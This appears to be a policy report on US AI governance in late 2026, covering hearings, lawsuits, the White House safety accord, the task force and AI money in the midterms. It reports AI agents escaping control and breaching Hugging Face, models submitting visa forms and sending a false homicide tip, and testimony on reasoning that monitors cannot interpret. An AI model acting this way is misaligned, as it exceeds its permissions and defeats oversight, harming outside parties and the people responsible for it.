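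In November, lawyers were still debating whether companies needed an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. The option in the last row of the table would avoid the question, because companies required by law to wait would not need to agree on anything. But it would require binding federal rules. The administration rejected both such rules and the exemption, so each company could slow down only on its own.

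### Trump's answer

Trump replied on Truth Social on 14 September that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. He argued that his administration had already stopped AI executives from doing bad things, naming Amodei, who he said was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also argued that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". A slowdown, he wrote, would mainly benefit China, and "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also warned Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose", his name for data centres, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*.

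He was right that the government has considerable power over released models, as Anthropic had discovered in June. But the Hugging Face breach began during an internal test, and no federal agency is responsible for checking a company's safeguards at that stage. Criminal law is also hard to apply, because computer-crime statutes traditionally require proof that a person meant to do wrong, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did.

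His point about China is stronger against a pause than against a 30-day review. Chinese developers would not be part of an agreement between American companies, so a six-month pause could erase most or all of the American lead, unless China also slowed down or relied heavily on copying American models.

Some of his own aides apparently disagreed with him. *'Traitors beware': Trump goes berserk at dire calls to address existential threat* (2026), from Raw Story, a site hostile to Trump, reports that they had urged him to announce AI regulations in a prime-time address. Trump went further on 19 September, writing of attempts to slow AI down that he would "not stand by and let this happen" (Ayobami, 2026, *I won't tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*). Ten days later, six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House.

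### Congress wakes up

At the start of September, the Senate was in recess until the 14th, and the House had cancelled two weeks of its calendar so members could campaign. Twenty representatives had asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings on the Hugging Face breach, but Irwin found no committee preparing to hold one.

That changed within a week of her article, when Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had helped to defeat the state-law moratorium, opened an investigation on 10 September through the Senate subcommittee he chairs. In his letter to Altman he called OpenAI "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew that the agents were out of control. He also complained that the company had redacted important details from its August report, and gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Solender and Curi (2026), who obtained the letter, add in *OpenAI faces GOP-led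 Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* that the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was incomplete and limited in scope. Hawley therefore had good reason to ask for the documents himself.

On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. OpenAI answered both senators by pointing to its published report and calling the breach an important warning, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

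Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to appear. Besides Painter, senators heard from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said the companies could fully automate AI research within two years. Kokotajlo worried that the companies would then put AI in charge of building its successors, with less and less human supervision.

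Companies often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down. Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could not clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language they couldn't fully follow, and he knew of no reliable solution.

Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described a more ordinary attack, in which someone used an AI system to rapidly try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Better security can therefore prevent some of the harm without regulating models, though Gaudette said many small American utilities lack the staff and money for it.

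Senators' views on China only partly followed party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that America would fall behind if it slowed down alone, which put him closer to the Republican Joni Ernst than to Gallego. Democrats who want stricter rules cannot assume that their own party will accept a slowdown.

### Who should pay for the damage

Hawley was more interested in liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, and asked why Congress should not treat this as a standard doctrine of American law.

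Existing law protects victims less. Someone who causes an accident usually has to pay only if they were negligent, meaning they failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability, under which they pay however careful they were, covers some defective products and a few activities such as blasting with explosives. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law might all apply to AI agents, but he expected years of confusing court decisions. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule probably would not cover the Hugging Face breach.

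Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators, because no agency has to write technical standards. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 2%. A company that must pay for the accident would save $80 million on average, so it will buy the safeguard without being told to. But the incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $500 billion that risks causing $5 trillion of damage can lose only a tenth of that amount. Liability is therefore a sensible response to ordinary hacking, but a poor one to the catastrophes that the Anthropic researchers described.

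### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, alleging that the company broke the state's law against unauthorised access to computers. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

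OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious. LASST has two difficulties. California's law is aimed at people who knowingly enter a system without permission, so the group must connect the agents' actions to what OpenAI itself knew. The law also generally gives the owner of the affected computers the right to sue, and Hugging Face has not joined the case. No ruling had been reported by early December.

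On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. The state is a stronger opponent because it does not have to show that it owned the computers. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, which is one reason the details matter. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of press reports.

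### Alarm or self-interest

Ferguson's suspicion of the companies is reasonable. Four companies near the front of a race would benefit from an agreement to stop racing, since each could spend less on computing power without losing its place. Expensive safety rules could also shut out newcomers, as Vance had implied in Paris. And OpenAI has not always acted as if it wanted the public to understand the danger. It released GPT-6 Astra while keeping quiet about the German website, and Altman stayed away from the hearing.

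But self-interest doesn't explain the researchers' warnings well. Coxon gave up his job to accuse two employers of recklessness, which didn't help the market position of either. The incidents are also real, whatever anyone hoped to gain by discussing them. OpenAI lost money by pausing its training twice and delaying a model. A slowdown would also hurt the leading developers, because it would give Chinese developers and smaller American ones time to catch up unless the rules bound them as well.

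A company that sincerely feared the technology might still keep releasing models if it expected its rivals to carry on, so the continued releases do not prove that the companies' fears were insincere. An agreement would be meant to change that situation. Coxon's complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI are too busy trying to beat each other fits this explanation.

The alarm is therefore probably genuine, especially among researchers, but that is no reason to let the companies write the remedy. They would be much more believable if, in exchange for an antitrust exemption, they offered to accept independent inspections and publish incidents promptly, since a cartel would gain nothing from either condition. After what happened with the German website, Congress would be unwise to leave prompt publication to OpenAI's discretion.

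## The voluntary accord and the AI task force

On 29 September 2026, ten days after promising not to let anyone slow AI down, Trump signed the Joint Commitment, a page of safety promises, with the leaders of six AI companies. It goes further than the June review of new models by covering what models do inside the companies, where the Hugging Face breach began. It contains no penalties, but officials expect the fear of shareholder lawsuits to make companies keep their word. However, such lawsuits punish lies about safety controls much more reliably than they punish poor controls.

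### Who wrote it and who signed

The idea for the accord came from one of the companies. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to the other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Two people familiar with the meeting said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

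Besides Trump, Zuckerberg and Huang, the signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. Some reports give Musk's company as xAI and others as SpaceX. Both are right, because Musk founded xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

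Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign. The accord therefore does not cover Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which the June review also exempts.

### The four points

The signed page has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it. Each company promises to:

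1. Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and asks companies to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. "Empower an internal team" to make sure that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
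3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. Set up an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The first point improves on the June order, under which the government selects models only by their hacking ability and asks for them shortly before release. A company that kept this promise would also monitor whether its models can help with biological and chemical weapons, starting during training.

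The second point depends on how much authority "empower" gives the internal team. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face breach, while executives pressed for faster testing. Duball summarises the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Some OpenAI employees saw the danger but lacked the authority to make executives wait, and the accord does not say that the internal team can stop a test or a launch.

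The board committee has a similar weakness at some companies. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

Several signatories were already doing some of this or had promised to. They also agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump signed too, although he had spent the previous two weeks dismissing calls for new rules.

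### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", so the signatories have given their word but no court can hold them to it. He also called it "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The comparison to a constitution overstates the accord's legal force, since judges can enforce a constitution.

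He defended what he called "self-policing" by telling reporters it was "very hard" for someone to come and "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is true, but the defence is awkward because the document's third point relies on outsiders doing exactly that.

Supporters of light regulation mostly welcomed the accord. In the Cato Institute article *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

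### Whether shareholders could enforce it

Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of Trump's AI task force, thinks the accord has more legal force than it appears to. He directs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, and was previously a partner in Marc Andreessen's investment firm. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor and other officials expect that outside audits and reports to boards will have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary government oversight.

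The reasoning is that a publicly traded company cannot legally deceive investors about anything important. If it does, investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue. Audits and board reports leave a written record of what the company knew, which makes deception easier to prove.

An invented case shows how this would work. In January, an outside auditor tells the board of a listed AI company that its monitoring covers only 60% of the agents it tests. In February, the chief executive, who has read the report, announces that the company monitors every agent and that an auditor has confirmed this. In June, an unmonitored agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the January report leaks. The share price falls from $200 to $180. People who bought shares between February and June sue for fraud, and have to prove five things:

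- The announcement was false. The auditor's report shows that it was.
- It mattered to investors. The fall in the share price is good evidence of this.
- The chief executive knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. Without an audit, this would be the hardest part to prove.
- The investors relied on the announcement. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume that they did, because the price reflects public information.
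- The lie caused their loss. If the whole stock market fell by 2% that day, $4 of the $20 has nothing to do with the company. Its lawyers would also blame part of the remaining $16 on the break-in itself.

If these investors bought 300 million shares and still held them in June, their claim would be worth at most $4.8 billion. Companies usually settle such cases for a small fraction of the estimated losses. A settlement of 5% would come to $240 million, and insurers might pay part of it. The hospital would get nothing from this lawsuit and would have to bring its own.

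The closest precedent is SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to get into American government agencies in 2020. Its shares lost more than a third of their value, a fall of more than $2 billion. Investors sued over the company's claims about its own security and settled for $26 million in 2022. The SEC sued in 2023, a judge threw out most of its case, and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025. Lawsuits of this kind can therefore succeed, but SolarWinds paid little compared with the fall in its market value, and the Trump administration abandoned a case much like the ones Kupor is relying on.

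Shareholders have also begun to sue over what companies say about AI. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* describes a class action against Upstart, an online lending platform. Because Upstart is a lender, we can infer little from the case about how a judge would treat false claims about frontier safety.

| What the company does | Could investors win? |
|---|---|
| Claims that an auditor approved its controls when the auditor had rejected them | Yes, if the share price falls when the truth comes out |
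| Warns that an agent might escape when it knows that one already has | Quite possibly |
| Says that it "takes safety seriously" | Probably not, because the claim is too vague |
| Says nothing about its controls | Usually not |
| Admits that its controls are weak | No, because it has deceived nobody |
| Describes its controls honestly, then has a catastrophic accident | No |

The biggest gap in Kupor's theory is that companies can stay silent. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a company does not break the main anti-fraud rule by leaving something out, unless the omission makes its other statements misleading. Under the four points, the auditors' reports go to the board, and there is no mention of publishing them. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell a company to carry out the audit and say as little as possible about it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice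 to clients, already urges companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". The theory could leave the public knowing less about safety than before.

Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing almost everything that might go wrong. Anthropic has filed to go public, and its registration statement has more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Investors who have received that warning will struggle to claim surprise. But the law is stricter about registration statements, because buyers who sue over a false one do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

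Shareholders could instead sue the directors for failing to supervise the company. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allow such claims only if directors made no real effort to oversee a serious risk or knowingly ignored warnings. A Delaware judge dismissed a claim like this against SolarWinds' directors. As of June 2026, no final Delaware decision had applied this duty of oversight to a failure of AI governance, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. The accord would help plaintiffs because a director who has received an auditor's warning can't claim to have been unaware of the risk.

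Kupor's theory works best for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia, whose shares have traded publicly for years. A privately held developer has far fewer shareholders and no daily share price to fall. The SEC has also made it easier for companies to avoid shareholder lawsuits by announcing in September 2025 that it would let them go public with rules that force shareholders into private arbitration.

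### What became of the promises of 2023

AI companies have made promises like these before. In July 2023, Biden persuaded seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to make eight voluntary commitments. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test models before release, to protect model weights and to publish reports on what their models could do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

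In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score all 16 companies. The average score was 53% of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

Some of those zeros probably reflect secrecy, since a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. But secrecy doesn't easily explain the differences between companies. Companies that had signed the same text varied widely in how much of it they carried out, at least as far as outsiders could see, and none of them was penalized.

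The 2026 accord is narrower than Biden's. It omits, for example, promises on labelling AI-generated content and on research into AI's effects on society. Its main addition is the chain from internal team to auditor to board. If that chain works, someone outside management will know whether a company has kept its promises. After 2023, this was often impossible to establish.

### The task force and its factions

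Trump announced the task force on 4 October as the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, are vice chairs, although some reports call them co-chairs. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

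Clayton's job is to bring together the government's scattered work on AI, as he does with the intelligence agencies. He chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, so he knows the law behind Kupor's theory better than almost anyone in government.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Counted from that day, its time runs out on 12 February 2027, about six weeks after the new Congress first sits. It also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on three areas of risk:

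- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity, and research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- control of AI models, and who is accountable for them

The members can only recommend policies to Trump, and they disagree about what to recommend. Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have privately pushed for some oversight, including the voluntary pre-release review. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Emil Michael worry that a slowdown or new rules would protect the leading companies from competition. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on the need to win.

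The sceptics of regulation look stronger within the task force. Michael is a vice chair, and Ferguson's suspicion of companies that lobby for rules brings him close to the sceptics' position. Kupor opposes building a regulatory system on what he called "a static set of knowledge", though he suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. The factions may disagree less than they seem to. Bessent and Wiles have mainly encouraged a voluntary review, so even if they prevailed, Trump might not ask Congress for binding rules.

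### The visa applications

The task force issued its first directive before it had held a formal meeting. In late September, Anthropic discovered that its models had misused outside websites during tests. One had used the State Department's public form to submit one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had not processed any of them, and an official said the model had not hacked its systems. An Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

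The damage was slight, but Anthropic took more than four months to discover the application its model had made in May. The first point of the Joint Commitment is meant to prevent such delays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since revised how it runs these tests.

On 9 October, the task force's leaders told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

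The directive was stern but left out most of what a company would need to obey it. It did not define an incident or state the penalty for hiding one. It instructed companies to honour their obligations and referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with them, presumably the Joint Commitment. But none of the Joint Commitment's four points requires a company to tell the government anything, and Congress has not given the task force any power to demand reports.

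California's SB 53 also requires companies to report incidents, but only serious ones, and a batch of fake visa forms probably would not qualify. The task force's directive could cover nearly anything. OpenAI could argue that most of the 80-plus losses of control cited in California's lawsuit were too trivial to report, and there is no published definition that could be used to refute this.

### The December deadlines

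When the companies signed the accord, they set no dates. They did so on 3 December, at a meeting with Clayton, his three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| By | What the company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Put some of its own staff in charge of watching over model safety |
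| 31 December 2026 | Signed up an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Published a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Tried to get its independent directors together to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything, but they are so tight that the first board reviews may not mean much. A company could adopt its minimum standards on 31 January and have its directors review them the same day, before the auditor had tested anything. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and they set no date by which the auditors must finish.

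**Who could do the audits.** The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so two kinds of organisation could qualify. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research know how to test whether a model is hiding something, but they are small, and six companies need to hire someone within four weeks. The large accounting firms have thousands of staff who check whether companies follow their own procedures, but they have far less experience with frontier models. One of them, EY, has already published advice for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). A sensible audit would probably involve both kinds of organisation.

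Either way, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, and it failed at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. Nobody licenses or inspects AI auditors, so a developer can look for a lenient one.

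The accord gives auditors no right to particular records, so what they would see depends on each contract. To check the monitoring properly, they would need to examine unreleased models, logs of agents' actions in tests and staff reports to executives. Even after a public scandal, METR and Redwood Research got only limited scope when they reviewed the Hugging Face breach.

The auditors' task is also narrow, because the accord has them assess whether a company's controls operate as intended, not whether the intended controls are good enough. If a company intends to check one in every hundred test runs and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended, even though nobody looks at the other 99.

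The accord prescribes no consequence for a company that misses a date. In 2025, Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. It delivered the final version about three months late and faced only some bad press.

A company that misses the deadline could still face consequences outside the accord. The Commerce Department could use export controls against its models, as it did with Anthropic's in June, although a missed deadline would be a weak reason to do so. Investors would have little to sue over unless the company claimed to have met the deadline or had never intended to meet it.

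The FTC has a better tool, because it can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. In 2019, Facebook (now Meta) paid $5 billion after the agency accused it of deceiving users about privacy in breach of an earlier settlement. As FTC chair, Ferguson could in principle enforce a voluntary commitment by suing a company that broke it. But Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

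State attorneys general can bring similar cases without waiting for Trump, as eight did against OpenAI in October. WilmerHale therefore advises companies to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and the states.

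## AI money and the 2026 midterm elections

Congress could turn AI companies' voluntary promises into binding law, so their executives and investors had good reason to care who won the elections of 3 November 2026. Many gave money to super PACs, but the largest network, which wanted light regulation, got little for its spending. Democrats won both chambers by a wide margin. Anger about AI, especially about data centres, probably helped them in some races but almost certainly did not decide who controls Congress.

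### A strategy borrowed from crypto

The AI groups copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors funded in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Fairshake built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted strict crypto rules, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who then chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million to defeat him, and he lost to Bernie Moreno. In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators voted for a crypto bill that the industry wanted.

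The strategy can work even if the group fights very few races. Suppose a group has $100 million and needs $10 million to defeat a member of Congress, which is enough to attack only ten members. If 50 members are thinking of supporting a strict bill and none knows who the ten will be, each faces a one-in-five risk of a $10 million campaign against them. After one or two colleagues lose, the rest may drop the bill, and the group keeps most of its money.

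The threat of campaign spending works only if politicians believe that the money will hurt them and that nobody will spend as much to defend them. Both were plausible for crypto in 2024, because few voters cared about it and its critics had no rich supporters. AI was a harder case because most voters wanted stricter rules and one of the leading AI companies was willing to fund a campaign for such rules.

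### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, the biggest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, which is close to Trump's position. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Brockman separately gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. These were personal gifts and did not come from OpenAI.

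Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift for the nonprofit's other work leaves more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

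| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules and one national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Best-known backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Parties supported | Both, through separate arms | Both, through separate arms |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

By late June, groups that wanted regulation, such as Public First, had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by Leading the Future and its allies, according to figures from the AI newsletter Transformer that Fortune (2026) reported. Leading the Future had a much larger fund but had spent less of it.

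### The race in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores was an obvious target for Leading the Future. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act as a member of the State Assembly, and in 2026 he ran for Congress in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the real contest was the June primary. If Bores had lost badly after heavy advertising against him, legislators in other states might have hesitated to write similar laws.

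Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, or 42% of their spending on primaries nationwide. He came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and held a similar position on it. It is hard to credit the network's money with the result, because AI money supporting Bores was nearly twice the amount opposing him. Lasher had other advantages, including his past work for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman whose seat they were seeking.

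Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Bores's supporters had hoped to say they had elected an outspoken champion of AI regulation. In late June, Kovacevich thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

The Fairshake strategy relies on warning other politicians, and this race was a weak warning. Legislators who write AI bills now know that opponents might spend $8 million against them, but also that someone might spend $15 million in reply. The fight also made AI more prominent. Bores told The Intercept, the news site that published Sledge's analysis, that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

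Fortune reported, however, that the New York race was the only one up to that point in which both sides had fought each other. Candidates elsewhere could not count on help from Public First.

### Safe seats and a loss in South Carolina

Much of Leading the Future's other spending went to candidates who would probably have won anyway. In the Texas primaries, its Republican arm, American Mission, spent $747,550 supporting Gober and $511,025 supporting Steinmann. Both won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* cites this as a sign that neither race was ever close.

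Such spending is not necessarily wasted. A new member of Congress may be grateful for the help, and a long list of winners makes a super PAC look powerful. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, found in *Election results* that super PACs focused on crypto and AI got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but that only 72% of their primary money went to the winning side. They did worse where they spent most, as one would expect if many of their successes came from small sums spent on favourites. Her figures combine the two industries, so the rate for AI groups alone may differ.

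The AI groups became much more cautious after the primaries. Five days before the election, Sledge compared their spending records with independent ratings of each race and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which could decide who controlled Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash across its network.

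Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a nonprofit that campaigns against corporate money in politics, thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The timing fits, because opposition to data centres grew during the summer. A simpler explanation is that a group that wants favours from the next Congress, whichever party runs it, benefits from supporting candidates who are certain to be in it. Neither explanation suggests that the groups were confident AI money could swing a close race.

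Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. That was nearly half of the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election. South Carolina normally votes Republican, so the loss was embarrassing. But Republicans lost in several such states that night, and $4.8 million was unlikely to protect Graham from a national swing.

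AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, which Stan cites. Totals of around $50 million usually include only spending through the primaries or only spending by the two main networks. Even $79 million is much less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Elon Musk spent trying to elect Republicans.

Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, about $80 million less than it started with. It spent around $32 million of the difference directly on races. According to Sledge, the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

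Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose president had helped fund Leading the Future, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but this gives Public First too much credit. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune count cited by Stan. If Republicans lost whether or not they wanted AI safety rules, their party probably hurt them more than their views on AI did.

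Members of Congress also still have reason to worry about the money. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that they will now be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. That is probably true for general elections, where AI money had little visible effect. But a member with a safe seat is most at risk in a primary, where fewer people vote and $1 million goes further, and White's figures offer little reassurance about that risk.

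### What candidates told voters about technology

The super PACs' advertisements mostly avoided AI, but many candidates attacked the technology industry. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for large technology companies, searched political advertisements from 1 July to 30 October for what it calls "tech accountability" messages. Its report *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which at least one campaign used such messages.

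| | House | Senate | Governor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races with such advertisements | 100 | 17 | 19 | 136 |
| Democratic campaigns using them | 91 | 16 | 18 | 125 |
| Republican campaigns using them | 18 | 2 | 8 | 28 |

The messages appeared in about a quarter of House races and more than half of the races for governor. Republicans used them in eight of the 19 races for governor on the list, but in only 18 of the 100 House races. One likely reason for the difference is that governors have real power over data centres and are held accountable for them, as Greg Abbott found in Texas.

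Most of the Democratic advertisements linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption. Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, blamed data centres for rising bills. In Texas, James Talarico attacked his opponent, Ken Paxton, for taking donations from the industry. In North Carolina, Democrats ran an advertisement criticising the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC, American Mission, which had spent $509,067 to help her win her primary.

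The count is useful, but it does not measure how much candidates talked about AI. Tech Oversight searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", and its published list does not include "artificial intelligence". An advertisement about children on social media would count, while one about AI taking people's jobs might not. A race also counts the same whether a campaign showed one cheap online advertisement or spent millions on television. The group argues that it probably undercounted, because it could not monitor every station or any streaming service. That is reasonable for technology advertisements as a whole, but any it missed were not necessarily about AI.

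Tech Oversight also cites estimates that campaigns spent a combined $60 million on advertisements mentioning these subjects. From 2020 to 2024, by its count, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. The exact figures deserve some caution because the group wants Democrats to believe that the message wins elections, but the group's choice of search terms is unlikely to explain such a large change.

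The group's best argument is that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so more than 100 campaigns must have found that this one worked. The message's wide use shows what campaign professionals believed about voters, but not how many votes it won, partly because there were almost no close races without it to use as a comparison. Campaigns used it in every race for governor that the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rated a toss-up, and in 86% of toss-up Senate races.

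### The result

The morning after the election, Democrats looked as though they might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They did finish with 56 in the Senate. By 22 November they had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 44, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Republicans had won at least 173, and four races were still open, including two going to run-offs in Louisiana in December.

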